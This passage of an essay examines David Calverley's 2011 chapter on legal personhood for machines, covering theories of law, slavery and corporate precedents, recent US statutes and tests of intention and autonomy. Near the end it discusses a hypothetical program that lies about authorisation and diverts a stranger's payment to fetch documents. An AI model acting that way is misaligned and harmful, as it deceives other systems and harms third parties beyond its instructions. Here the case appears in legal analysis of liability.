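# David J. Calverley's "Legal Rights for Machines: Some Fundamental Concepts" (2011)

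## The chapter, its question and the papers behind it

*Legal Rights for Machines: Some Fundamental Concepts* (2011) is a book chapter in which the lawyer David J. Calverley asks what a machine would have to be like before anyone could judge, on principle, a claim that it has legal rights. Machine ethics is mostly about getting machines to behave well towards people, but Calverley considers what the law might one day owe a machine. The chapter appears on pages 213 to 228 of *Machine Ethics*, a collection edited by Michael Anderson of the University of Hartford and Susan Leigh Anderson of the University of Connecticut for Cambridge University Press. It is chapter 13, the last in the part of the book on issues concerning machine ethics.

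Non-humans can have legal rights. A company, for example, can own a building and sue its tenants, and for those purposes the law counts it as a person. Being human has not always been enough to have such rights, since the law of the American South treated enslaved people as property before the Civil War. In 1992, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an artificial intelligence could become a legal person, and Calverley draws on him repeatedly.

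Calverley admits that many people find the idea absurd because they cannot see how metal, silicon and plastic could earn rights. He replies that engineers are moving quickly, above all towards robots with human features, and that a conscious machine's claim to some class of rights "should be discounted only with great caution". This is a much weaker claim than that machines deserve rights. His stated aim in *Legal Rights for Machines* is to explain what law is and how it developed, because he thinks the debate is meaningless until people share that understanding. He also hopes the explanation will influence how engineers design such machines and how society receives them. He warns developers that if they claim too much for an invention, they may set off calls for a ruling on its legal status.

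Calverley came to the question as a practising lawyer. According to the biographical note to his published lecture, Calverley (2007), he graduated in law from Columbia and had spent 30 years in private practice, mostly in complex litigation, including environmental and agricultural biotechnology work. By 2005 he was also a research fellow at Arizona State University's Center for Law, Science and Technology. The university awarded him a Master of Science in 2011 for a thesis on the same question, which is the fullest statement of his views. *Analytic Functionalism as a Foundation for the Contention that a Non-Biological Machine* (Calverley, 2011) argues that an android with the right characteristics could be both a legal and a moral person.

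### The terms

A legal right is a claim that a legal system recognises and its courts will enforce, while a moral right is one that a being has whether or not any statute mentions it. People often confuse the two, as Calverley complains. The difference matters here because a being might deserve decent treatment and still have no standing in court.

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. The classical formula is that it can own property, sue and be sued. It need not be alive, and Calverley accepts that even a mountain might be a legal person for limited purposes. He uses "human" only for members of the species *Homo sapiens* and "person" without regard to species. His general term for an artificial being is "non-biological machine", which in the thesis is interchangeable with "android", a very humanlike robot.

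Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe, want and intend. For example, we might say that a woman took her umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Calverley thinks that courts explain behavior in the same way when they decide whether someone is to blame, and much of his case for machines depends on this idea.

The last distinction is between functional and phenomenal consciousness. Calverley (2005), in *Toward a Method for Determining the Legal Status of a Conscious Machine*, explains it with a duck. An artefact that looks, talks and walks like a duck is a conscious duck in the functional sense. To be phenomenally conscious, it must also feel "duckie" from the inside. So a robot that snatches its hand from a flame, reports pain and avoids the stove next time may have all the functions of pain, but someone can still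 wonder whether it feels any pain.

### From 2003 to 2011

Calverley gave an unpublished paper on rights for artificial intelligence at Yale in 2003 and published a short one on the ethics of AI design in 2004. The argument that led to the chapter began with the duck paper, which he wrote for a symposium on machine consciousness held by the society AISB at the University of Hertfordshire in April 2005. He began by asking what it would take to hold a machine itself responsible for the harm it does, whereas other writers had asked when the designer of an autonomous program is liable. He took his answer from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a person is autonomous when she cares which of her own desires moves her to act.

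Later in 2005 he wrote a second paper, for an American Association for Artificial Intelligence symposium on machine ethics. He added intentionality, in the legal sense of acting deliberately, to his argument and supported it with experiments on how ordinary people decide whether someone acted on purpose. The experiments he later cites are mostly by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe. He also discussed slavery and the old dispute over whether a corporation is a person, subjects on which he later relied mainly on the philosophers Peter French, Thomas Donaldson and Patricia Werhane.

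In a 2006 article in *Connection Science*, Calverley turned from legal to moral rights. He asked whether our relationship to androids is like our relationship to animals, and so whether the arguments of animal advocates such as Peter Singer and Tom Regan might also apply to androids.

The 2008 article in *AI and Society* presented intentionality and autonomy together as the two attributes that could support legal personhood. Calverley (2007) made the argument from intentionality in a December 2006 lecture that drew on the then-unpublished article. He saw no theoretical reason to deny legal personhood to a machine that can form an intention from a desire and a belief, and act on that intention.

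The thesis of May 2011 collects most of this work, and Calverley says the bulk of it had appeared before, apart from a chapter on reason in Aristotle, Cicero and Aquinas. However, it bases the argument on a theory of mind, the analytic functionalism of the philosopher David Lewis. On that theory, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and we learn what the roles are from everyday talk about beliefs and desires. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and pull away, so something made of silicon would be in pain if it had a state that played this role.

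Between 2005 and 2011 Calverley revised his claims about consciousness, in text he otherwise reuses almost word for word. In the AISB paper he imagines a machine that breaks the law to get a friend a birthday present, and suggests that a machine able to govern its own desires like this would be phenomenally conscious. In the thesis he tells the same story but concludes only that the machine would be functionally equivalent to a human. By 2011 he had also cut the word "conscious" from his definition of "person", which in 2005 covered "conscious beings irrespective of species boundaries". He now writes that for law, phenomenal consciousness "simply may not matter". This makes his test far easier to apply, since no court can observe whether a machine has feelings, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that rights exist to protect beings that feel.

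### What the chapter keeps and what it drops

Cambridge published the chapter online on 1 June 2011, within weeks of the thesis. The latest works in the chapter's source list date from 2006, while the thesis cites newspaper stories from 2009 and 2010. Calverley therefore probably wrote most or all of the chapter some years before it appeared, perhaps closer in time to the 2008 article than to the thesis.

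| Sources cited | AISB paper, 2005 | Thesis, May 2011 | Chapter, June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal theorists, such as John Austin, H. L. A. Hart and John Finnis | yes | yes | yes |
| Frankfurt on autonomy | yes | yes | yes |
| Solum on legal personhood for AI | yes | yes | yes |
| French, Donaldson and Werhane on corporations | no | yes | yes |
| Malle and Knobe on acting deliberately | no | yes | no |
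| Singer on animals | yes | yes | no |
| Regan on animals | no | yes | no |
| Lewis on functionalism | no | yes | no |

If Calverley took up functionalism only for the thesis, the likely date explains why Lewis is missing. It does not explain the other gaps, since Malle and Knobe published their study in 1997 and Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. Calverley knew both works and seems to have left them out by choice. John Searle, the best-known opponent of the idea that a machine could have a mind, is also missing, although he appears in both the AISB paper and the thesis.

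All this is evidence only of emphasis. Calverley could easily describe the everyday idea of acting on purpose without citing the psychologists, and French's presence on the list makes it likely that he does, because French's case for corporations is that they act intentionally. Still, the reference list of *Legal Rights for Machines* is that of a piece on legal theory and the philosophy of action, with the laboratory work and the animals removed. It adds one legal source that neither the AISB paper nor the thesis cites, a 1992 article by J. T. McHugh on the difference between a person and a human being in law. The list still includes robotics, with work by Hiroshi Ishiguro, the Japanese builder of lifelike androids, and several of his colleagues.

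The main question has also shifted. The AISB paper discusses a machine's possible rights but is mainly about responsibility, whereas the chapter's title refers to rights.

### Animals, LaChat and the warning to developers

Because of the analogy with animals, Calverley thinks developers should worry long before they build anything like a human. For most of Western history, he says, animals were property and their treatment raised few moral questions. Descartes thought they were no different from machines, so hitting a dog with a hammer mattered no more than hitting a clock. Kant objected to cruelty to animals only because it might make people crueller to each other. Bentham broke with this view by asking whether animals can suffer. Singer built on Bentham and wrote about animals' interests, while Regan claimed rights for any creature that is the "subject-of-a-life", with beliefs, desires,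 memory, feelings and a sense of its own future.

Calverley infers that an android at least as complex as an animal could have moral rights on the same grounds, but it would not follow that the android is a legal person. Laws against cruelty restrain humans but do not let an animal bring a case in its own name. Animals also do not take on duties. Calverley remarks that nobody would charge a well-fed cat with manslaughter for killing a mouse. In the usual terms, the cat is a moral patient, meaning that others can wrong it, but not a moral agent, because it cannot itself do wrong.

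Calverley only partly addresses a difficulty with the analogy with animals. The animal advocates mostly appeal to what an animal feels. For the lawyer Gary Francione, the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure is enough by itself. An android that only behaves as though it were hurt would not obviously qualify, and Calverley sets aside the question of feeling. He holds that moral rights have a lower threshold than legal ones, yet he finds nothing that warrants moral consideration in IDA, a program he calls arguably functionally conscious. He explains that nobody has yet worked out which functions would be enough, but if that is so, nobody knows where the lower threshold lies.

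If a half-built android might already be a moral patient, building one looks like an experiment on a subject who never consented. Calverley takes this idea from Michael LaChat's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986). LaChat, who taught at a Methodist seminary in Ohio, assumed that engineers could in principle make a person and used the rules of medical research to ask whether they should try. Since the Nuremberg trials, codes of medical ethics have put the subject's safety above the benefit to society, and they are especially strict about experiments that don't benefit the subject. Creating an artificial person seems to be such an experiment, because no one exists beforehand whom it could help.

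LaChat gives two reasons why this risk is harder to justify than the one parents take with every child. Long experience of human birth has taught people how to protect a fetus, but the makers of an artificial person would have almost no such knowledge. Humanity also needs children to survive, while artificial persons are a luxury. He concludes that an experiment aimed at producing a self-aware, communicating person is prima facie immoral, meaning that it is wrong unless something weightier overrides the objection.

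The second reason seems weaker. Most couples have children for reasons other than saving the species, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. The argument from ignorance is better, but it weakens as knowledge grows, as LaChat recognized. He writes that the experiment might be legitimate if the makers could guarantee all the conditions of a sound birth in advance. Calverley quotes LaChat's conclusion in both 2005 and 2011 but omits this qualification, which makes LaChat sound more absolute than he was.

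Calverley fears that the argument will persuade people. Nobody objects to a welding robot, but each humanlike attribute that designers add, such as language or the ability to sense pain, strengthens the case for stopping them. Calverley wants the ethical work done early so that critics do not shut the research down before anyone can test it.

LaChat is not on the chapter's source list, and the summary gives a different warning, that what developers say about their machines could lead to a legal ruling. The most similar remark in the earlier papers is in the introduction to the AISB paper, where Calverley advises anyone who plans to claim that a machine is the equivalent of a human to find out early whether the claim will withstand scrutiny.

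In his lecture, Calverley expected machines' claims to personhood to clash with intellectual property law. The owner of an intelligent machine would argue, much as a Southern cotton grower did in 1820, that he had put his money into this property and depended on it for his livelihood. The machine would answer that it meets the criteria for a person and that nobody can own it. Calverley recalled that the US patent office had turned down a patent on a chimera, an organism with cells from genetically distinct sources, because no one can patent human life. He thought a similar argument could defeat a company's control over anything with the characteristics of a full legal person.

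## What law is, and who can be a person under it

In his thesis, Calverley builds his account of law on a definition by the legal scholar Stephen Morse, who calls law a "socially constructed, intensely practical evaluative system of rules and institutions". Morse thinks law is meant to guide human action so that people can live together. The chapter *Legal Rights for Machines* probably gives a similar account, since its source list includes Morse's paper and most of the legal theorists cited in the thesis, though not Thomas Aquinas or the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen.

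In a paper for a conference on neuroscience and law, Morse argued that only persons can deliberate about what to do and use reasoning to decide how to act. At the same conference, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and a co-author called such a being a "practical reasoner". They added that responsibility is something people ascribe to each other and that no one will ever find it in a brain.

Calverley saw this view as a problem for anyone who claims that a machine could be legally responsible, but it also helps their case, because if responsibility isn't in the neurons, a machine's lack of neurons is no objection. However, Gazzaniga also calls responsibility a matter of social choice, and a society could choose to ascribe it only to humans. Whether that choice could be legally wrong depends on what makes something law.

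### Two theories of law

Natural law theories hold that law is tied to morality and that some rights exist before any statute. Aquinas, their best-known medieval defender, thought that humans use reason to pursue the end of sharing in God's goodness. The tradition's slogan is that an unjust law is no law. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius and John Locke based rights on human nature, and the drafters of the American Declaration of Independence later took up the idea.

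Modern natural law theorists rely less on God. John Finnis starts from basic goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and treats law as a way to coordinate people so they can pursue these goods. Lon Fuller argued that law exists to subject conduct to rules and so must meet certain moral standards of its own. For Ronald Dworkin, legal principles are moral propositions grounded in past statutes and precedents, so working out what the law is requires moral judgement.

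Legal positivism is a family of theories holding that social facts, not moral merit, determine what counts as law. Jeremy Bentham dismissed natural rights as "nonsense on stilts". His follower John Austin held that law is what the sovereign commands and backs with punishment. H. L. A. Hart objected that this makes law too much like a threat. He thought a legal system rests on a convention shared by judges about which rules count as law. Joseph Raz describes law as an institution that claims authority to tell people what they have reason to do, so that they don't have to settle the moral question themselves each time.

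Suppose an android asks a court to stop its owner from dismantling it, and no statute or precedent covers androids. A natural lawyer would ask what the android is like, because it might have rights that the legislature never mentioned. A positivist would say that it has no legal right, however clever it is, until someone with the power to make law grants one. The positivist might still think this is a serious gap in the law and campaign to close it.

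Machines do not automatically have rights under natural law, however. If rights come from being human, an android has none. If they come from some feature that humans happen to have, whether an android has rights depends on the feature. Calverley quotes Locke's view that "person" applies "only to intelligent Agents capable of a Law, and Happiness and Misery". A machine might well be an intelligent agent capable of a law, but happiness and misery seem to require feelings, which Calverley hopes to leave out.

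### The common ground

Without choosing between the two theories, Calverley argues that both assume the people subject to law can think about what they are doing and act on the result. Whether a rule comes from God, human nature or Parliament, there is no point in issuing it to something that can't take it into account. If so, a machine that reasons about its conduct is at least the kind of thing that can be subject to law.

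Even a strict positivist would find this hard to reject as a claim about duties. Austin defined law as rules laid down "for the guidance of an intelligent being by an intelligent being", and punishment deters only those who can foresee it and change their behavior.

A newborn baby has legal rights even though she can't reason about them. She can inherit a house, and if someone injures her, a representative can sue in her name. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls infants passive legal persons, because other people administer their rights and nobody holds them responsible for what they do. So a positivist can accept everything Calverley says about practical reason and still deny that a being needs it to have rights.

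Practical reason does not guarantee rights either. Enslaved people could reason and follow rules, and lawmakers relied on this when they held them liable for crimes. As Kurki notes, the law treated slaves as persons for criminal liability but as nonpersons for most other purposes. Lawmakers can therefore impose duties on a practical reasoner while giving it almost no rights. An android that proves it can obey the law has likewise shown that it is fit to be punished, but not that it is entitled to rights. This seems to me the weakest point in the first half of Calverley's argument, since his chapter is about rights and the common ground is about duties.

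A natural lawyer can fill the gap by saying that it is unjust to impose duties on a being without offering it any protection. A positivist can agree but reply that unjust laws are still laws.

Calverley admits that under a theory like Kelsen's, lawmakers could define a legal person as anything they choose, much as Humpty Dumpty makes words mean whatever he likes. But he then supposes that law draws some of its concepts from outside itself, including the everyday ideas about minds that he calls folk psychology. Many legal systems do work this way, but Calverley has chosen a different theory of law here, and his choice gives a strict positivist no reason to do the same.

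Kurki has a better reply to Humpty Dumpty. A legislature can pass any law it likes, but what that law does is still an open question. Kurki asks whether lawmakers could make one particular sip of coffee a legal person. It is hard to say what such a law would mean, because nothing can go well or badly for a sip of coffee. Similarly, a statute that makes a river a person might be valid, but lawyers could still argue that the river itself does not hold the rights. Kurki concludes that legal persons must at least have interests, and that the candidates are mainly sentient beings and organised groups, with AI systems as a possible third case. So there are some limits on who can be a legal person, even for a positivist. But Kurki's requirement is having interests, whereas the attribute Calverley took from the two theories is the ability to reason.

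### Humans, persons and property

The Latin word *persona* originally meant an actor's mask. It came to mean the part the actor played, and only later the human being behind the mask. Calverley uses this history to argue that a person in law is still something like a role, which a human may or may not have and which something other than a human might fill.

Property is the third idea. In Locke's account, people own their labour and therefore what they make with it, which distinguishes persons from the property they own. An android seems to be property, since somebody built it and somebody paid for it, so Calverley looks for features that would make it an owner instead. He draws on the philosopher Amélie Rorty, who asked whether something must look like us or be made of the same material to be a person, or whether it need only function as we do, which Calverley thinks is enough.

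Calverley's main evidence that the law can distinguish being human from being a person is slavery. In Somerset's case (1772), Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner had brought him from the Americas to England, argued that he should go free. On Calverley's reading, the court had no doubt that Somerset was human. It freed him because no English law allowed anyone to hold a human being as property, and Calverley infers that he might have lost if such a law had existed. In Dred Scott (1857), the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Calverley reads Chief Justice Taney as holding that the Constitution did not protect Scott because the word "person" did not include slaves at the time of drafting.

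Calverley says the two rulings have the same rationale because both judges looked to positive law, meaning the law that humans have made. I think this misses an important difference in what the judges presumed. The English court presumed that a human was free unless a law provided otherwise, while Taney presumed that Scott was outside the Constitution's protection unless its drafters had meant to include him. No court today would extend the English presumption to an android, which would start as property and remain so unless a law or a very good argument changed its status.

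Calverley's account of Dred Scott is also open to question. Finnis, whom Kurki quotes, describes the case as deciding that black Africans could never become US citizens. Citizenship is narrower than legal personhood, since a foreign tourist can sue a hotel without being a citizen. Finnis's description also makes the ruling about race, whereas Calverley follows the historian Mark Tushnet in holding that race played only a small part in the legal arguments over slavery. Still, nobody disputes that courts have recognised people as human and denied them legal protection anyway, which is the point Calverley needs.

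The line between person and property was also not always sharp. The Roman jurist Gaius discussed slaves under both the law of persons and the law of things. According to Kurki, the idea that everything must be either a person or a thing, and never both, comes mostly from scholars of the Renaissance and later. So an android might not have to move from property to person in a single ruling.

### Corporations

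Companies are the opposite case, legal persons that are not human. In the Dartmouth College case (1819), the US Supreme Court relied on English precedent and a charter from George III to rule that a group of trustees could act as one body and hold land. Chief Justice Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". After the Civil War, companies began to invoke the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process. Congress had proposed the amendment in the aftermath of slavery, but the courts decided that "person" was broad enough to cover companies too.

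Lawyers explain these decisions in different ways. On the fiction theory, a company is a person only because lawmakers find it useful to treat it as one. On the aggregate theory, a company is a group of people acting together, and its rights belong to them. If the state seizes a bakery company's ovens, for example, it wrongs the shareholders on the aggregate theory, while on the fiction theory it infringes a right that the law gave to the company.

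The aggregate theory gives little support for treating an android as a legal person, because the android would not be exercising the rights of any group of humans, except perhaps its owners, who may want to keep it as property. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, accordingly calls the aggregate theory the least applicable to AI. Under the fiction theory, lawmakers could make an android a legal person at any time, but would do so only if they saw some advantage in it.

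Calverley cites the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who thought that calling something a person was a fiction if it had no intelligence or will. Calverley wants to do without this fiction, and an android that really had both qualities would not need it to count as a person. This puts him closer to what Chesterman calls the realist theory, on which some corporations exist and act in their own right before any law recognises them. The realist he relies on most is Peter French, who argues that companies can act intentionally. However, Chesterman observes that the realist theory appeals more to theorists than to the judges and legislators who decide such questions.

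Being human is neither sufficient nor necessary for legal personhood, since slaves were denied it and corporations have it. So a machine can't be ruled out as a legal person simply because it isn't human. But this doesn't settle which non-humans should qualify. Companies got their status largely because it was useful to the people who ran them and traded with them, and that implies nothing about robots.

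A further problem with the comparison to slavery is that it supports a machine's legal claim only if courts may apply some standard outside the positive law of the time. Most of us think Dred Scott was wrongly decided, not just that the law was different then. If Taney made a mistake about what Scott was owed, a court could make a similar mistake about an android, but if he correctly applied the law of his day, there was no legal mistake to repeat. Calverley acknowledged in the lecture that a moral dimension takes the question beyond strictly positive law, but he left open whether judges may rely on it.

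### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki argues that asking whether a machine could be a person is too crude, because legal personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties, and an entity can have some without the others. A baby has the passive ones, such as protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing in court. An adult also has active ones, such as the power to make contracts without a representative and liability for crimes. Animals in most Western countries have some legal protection against cruelty but very few of these rights and duties, so Kurki does not count them as legal persons.

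Lawmakers can also grant parts of the bundle for different kinds of reason, which Chesterman divides into inherent (what an entity deserves because of what it is) and instrumental (what everyone else gains). People usually propose legal personhood for AI on instrumental grounds, for example so that there is someone to sue when an autonomous system causes harm. Chesterman is sceptical because the gaps in liability are often smaller than people claim, and companies would have a strong incentive to shift the blame to their software if they could. An AI system would also need its own money to pay damages.

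I think this is the strongest rival to Calverley's approach, because it can explain who has legal rights now without any theory of what a person really is. Lawmakers let limited companies own property, such as warehouses, without checking whether companies can think. A legislature could also let delivery robots hold insurance money in their own names without checking whether the robots can think.

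Calverley has some room to accept this. He points out that children and people with serious mental impairments are persons for some purposes and not for others, and he allows that an entity could be a legal person without all the rights and duties of a human. But he would have to give up the idea of a single threshold that a machine must cross, because different rights and duties require different attributes. A machine would need interests of some kind before protecting it from harm made sense, and it would need to understand a contract before it could sign one for itself.

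The instrumental case for legal personhood also depends on practical reason. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued for letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. The commentary adds that an AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power, so the threat of losing them could give it a reason to behave. Chesterman had cautioned in 2020 that a fine would deter an AI system only if its programming made it pursue economic gain without regard to the criminal law itself. The scheme therefore depends on an agent that can foresee a penalty and adjust its conduct, as Austin assumed citizens could. Calverley's search for attributes still matters for duties meant to change behaviour and for any claim that a machine deserves its rights, but it matters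 much less when a legislature grants personhood only for convenience, such as to let an entity hold a bank account.

### The statutes since 2022

Some American legislatures have used the power that positivists say they have. Idaho enacted a law in 2022 under which artificial intelligence, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". A saving clause, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, protects the status of corporations that the state already recognised. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and a long list of other things.

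The debates in Idaho and Utah had little to do with the attributes of machines. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that the Idaho sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's sponsor said his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". This is the confusion of human and person that Calverley wrote against, and it is also wrong about Utah, where companies are still legal persons.

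AI Frontiers counts four states with laws against AI personhood. The other two, North Dakota (2023) and Tennessee (2026), have milder laws. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill before passing it and kept only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law, which entered the state's public acts in April 2026, is also a definition. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, it excludes artificial intelligence, software and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state code. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state was not among the four in September. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a similar law that month.

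A legislature can repeal a statute, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates its case when it says that every such law closes the question permanently. AI Frontiers argues more convincingly that AI systems had no rights to lose and that the main effect of these laws is to stop judges from recognising any. That effect matters for Calverley, who imagines someone judging a machine's claim on principle. In Idaho and Utah, a state judge who found that an android met all of Calverley's criteria would still have to reject its claim.

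There are two ways around the statutes. First, Calverley's thesis is about personhood under the Fourteenth Amendment, and a state legislature can't decide what "person" means in the federal Constitution. Second, the statutes don't say whether AI agents may run a corporation. Chesterman describes a proposal by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern in which someone sets up a company, makes an AI system a member and then resigns. Chesterman thinks this requires a tortured reading of American business law, but if it worked, the AI system, though not a person itself, would control a company that can own property and sue.

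By contrast, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that treating every future AI system as an object could make the law incoherent. People may want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and nobody can legally do these things with an object. They consider treating some advanced systems as persons instead. They distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from natural persons, whom the law merely recognises. Calverley's android would have to be a natural person in this sense, because he thinks its own nature would qualify it for personhood.

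The appeal to coherence is clever because positivists can accept it. Hart and Raz both wanted law to be consistent enough to guide people, and Alexander and colleagues cite them for that. But a legislature can also make the law coherent by denying machines legal rights. A Wisconsin bill introduced in 2026 would have barred AI systems from marrying and from holding any other legal right. That rule would have been consistent, so anyone who thinks it unfair to a sufficiently humanlike robot needs an argument based on the robot's characteristics.

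## Intentionality and autonomy as tests of personhood

Calverley bases the case for machines as legal persons on two characteristics, acting intentionally and being autonomous. In his thesis, he argues that a machine could be a legal person in its own right, and no longer just somebody's property, if people could infer both from its behaviour. The detail below comes from his thesis and other papers, though *Legal Rights for Machines* cites the same main philosophers.

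### Acting on purpose

Calverley uses "intentionality" in the legal sense of acting deliberately. Philosophers often use the word to mean that a thought is about something, as the belief that the White House is in Washington is about the White House.

On Calverley's account, an intention comes from a desire and a belief. Suppose a woman wants to catch a train and believes that a taxi will get her to the station in time. If she therefore decides to take one, she has formed an intention. The desire alone is not enough, because people want many things that they never decide to pursue. To take the taxi intentionally, she must also act on her decision, be aware of what she is doing and have the skill to do it. In his lecture, Calverley gives the example of someone who jumps off a bridge to fly to the moon, and who has the desire and the belief but lacks the skill.

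This model comes from experiments that Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe published in 1997. Malle and Nelson (2003) describe them in *Judging Mens Rea*, an article on the guilty state of mind that most crimes require. Participants first rated how intentional 20 behaviours were, on a scale from 0 to 7. About half the participants were given a definition of "intentional" before rating, but this did not affect how much they agreed. The ratings of any two people had an average correlation of 0.64, so people seem to share the concept already. In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar reports two replications of this study, with 46 and 817 participants, that supported the original findings.

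Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what it means to do something intentionally. Apart from those who only offered synonyms, nearly all mentioned desire, belief, intention or awareness. Nobody mentioned skill, but a further experiment showed that it matters. In it, 132 students read about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a film. The researchers varied whether David wanted to see the film, whether he knew that tails meant going, and whether he had learned to make a coin land as he liked. When he had both the desire and the belief, 81% of students said that he tried to get tails, compared with 21% when he had only the desire and 31% when he had only the belief. But only 3% said that he got tails intentionally if he lacked the skill, compared with 76% if he had it.

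Malle and Nelson conclude that courts should use "intention" as ordinary people do, because jurors will probably fall back on the everyday concept whatever the judge tells them. Calverley agrees that the legal definitions are confused and uses the everyday concept for his test. However, the coin study, which shows what people mean by "on purpose", was about a human. Someone could share that concept and still deny that a machine ever believes or wants anything.

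Moral judgement complicates the model further. In an experiment that Knobe published in 2003, a company chairman approves a project purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment. When the project harmed the environment, 82% of participants said that he did so intentionally, but only 23% said the same when it helped. Malle and Knobe's model requires a person to desire a result in order to bring it about intentionally, yet most participants called the harm intentional even though the chairman didn't want it. Calverley, who cites Knobe's work from that year, thinks designers may have to allow for this moral element. It could put machines at a disadvantage, because people might decide that a machine did harm on purpose long before they gave one credit for doing good.

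### Companies, computers and Solum's jury

Peter French argues that some non-humans, namely companies, already act intentionally in almost the everyday sense, and that this is part of what makes them moral persons with natural rights. He also requires a moral person to be able to change its behavior deliberately when it learns that it has unintentionally caused good or bad results. For example, a carmaker that discovers its brakes have been failing can redesign them and change how it tests them.

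Thomas Donaldson objects that a company consists of many people and so has no single intention. An android has no members, so the objection doesn't apply to androids, but it does weaken the company as a precedent. Donaldson also argues that having intentions is not enough for moral agency. Calverley remarks that this conflicts with most of the animal rights movement. This is a weak reply, because animal advocates mostly want animals to count as moral patients, not as agents who can do wrong.

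Patricia Werhane uses the example of a computer system to argue that something can appear to act intentionally without having real desires or beliefs. Calverley replies that engineers could build a system that has them, and he cites the philosopher John Pollock's theory of rational decision-making as a possible basis. He adds that Werhane has to assume that only felt intentions count, an assumption he thinks ordinary people do not share.

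Werhane does not need that assumption. An answering machine that tells callers the company wants to help them has no desire to help, whatever one thinks about feelings, because nothing in it works to bring the help about. Under the functionalism that Calverley adopts in the thesis, a desire has to play the right causal role. To answer Werhane, he therefore needs some evidence of how a machine works inside, as well as how it looks from outside.

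Calverley appeals to what a court would accept. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, imagined an AI that sues for its freedom under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The owner's lawyer could argue that behaving as if you know something is not the same as knowing it. Solum suspected that judges and juries "would be rather impatient" with this argument. He did not expect the AI to win easily, since jurors would start out very sceptical and nobody would credit a thermostat with beliefs. But he thought people's doubts might fade if they dealt every day with machines whose behaviour was as complex as a human's. Calverley concludes that functional intentionality is probably enough.

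Solum, however, was writing about the kind of intentionality that Calverley had set aside, the property of mental states being about something. He had in mind John Searle's objection that a program manipulates symbols without understanding what they mean. Calverley's use of the passage is partly fair, because neither a person nor an AI could act deliberately without states that are about something. Nobody can want a document, for example, unless the desire is about the document. But understanding isn't enough for deliberate action, since a system could understand every word of a contract and never decide to do anything.

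Showing what a jury would accept also doesn't show what it ought to accept, and Calverley set out to find a principle. His best defence is that the law takes its idea of intention from ordinary people, so their judgement settles the matter, but then he needs to know what they would say. McLaughlin and Rose asked people about robots of silicon and steel that were disposed to behave exactly as familiar living beings do. People largely rejected the view that such robots would share those beings' conscious states. Calverley's defence could still hold, since people might deny that a robot feels anything and still say that it broke a window on purpose.

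Brożek and Jakubiec (2017), in *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, also start from folk psychology but reach the opposite conclusion. They accept that legislators could make a machine legally responsible, because law is a matter of convention, but argue that autonomous machines should not be legal agents. Folk psychology alone therefore does not settle the question.

### Three kinds of autonomy

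Calverley distinguishes three things engineers mean by autonomy, mostly following Henry Hexmoor, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. A device may be autonomous because it carries out its user's preferences without supervision, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. It may have some discretion about how to reach goals someone else has set, like a purchasing program that haggles with a seller's program up to a fixed price. Or it may govern itself, controlling its own capacities and desires.

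In Calverley's view, only self-government makes a machine responsible. The vacuum cleaner is under its user's control, and the purchasing program follows priorities its operator chose. If either does damage, the law will treat the human who set the terms on which it acted as the cause.

Calverley identifies self-government with autonomy in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to smoke. If she wants the desire not to smoke to be the one she acts on, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Calverley considers her autonomous if she is also satisfied with that desire, and he calls this strong autonomy.

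Calverley (2007) mentions a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a dog that wasn't allowed on the chairs. The dog scratched at the front door until its owner got up to take it out, then ran back and jumped into the empty chair. Dennett saw this as second-order intentionality, but it does not amount to strong autonomy. The dog was thinking about what its owner would do. To be like the smoker, it would have to want the chair, want to be an obedient dog, and care which of these desires won.

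Frankfurt's account suits machines because it does not require freedom from causes. He rejected the view, held by some philosophers, that a person is responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. A program that always gives the same output for the same input seems to fail that test. Solum similarly thought that a free action is one with the right kind of cause, which is conscious reasoning and deliberation, and that an AI could be free in this sense.

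The condition that the agent be satisfied with her desires is more awkward. Calverley suggests that Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction goes back to David Hume, who thought that emotions drive moral judgement. If satisfaction is a feeling, then strong autonomy requires feelings, and therefore the phenomenal consciousness that Calverley hoped to do without. He could define satisfaction functionally, for example as having no tendency to change one's desires, but then a machine that couldn't examine its desires would count as perfectly satisfied, so he would also need to require that it can examine them.

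### The document and the birthday present

Calverley compares two machines that commit the same fraud. He programs the first to find some documents on the internet, giving it search criteria and leaving it to work out the rest. To get a document, it either lies to another program about being authorised to use a computer or manipulates another computer into paying a site's fee from a stranger's bank account. Its instructions didn't rule this out. Calverley thinks a court would have little difficulty ignoring the program's "autonomy" and holding the programmer liable, under rules such as strict liability for defective products.

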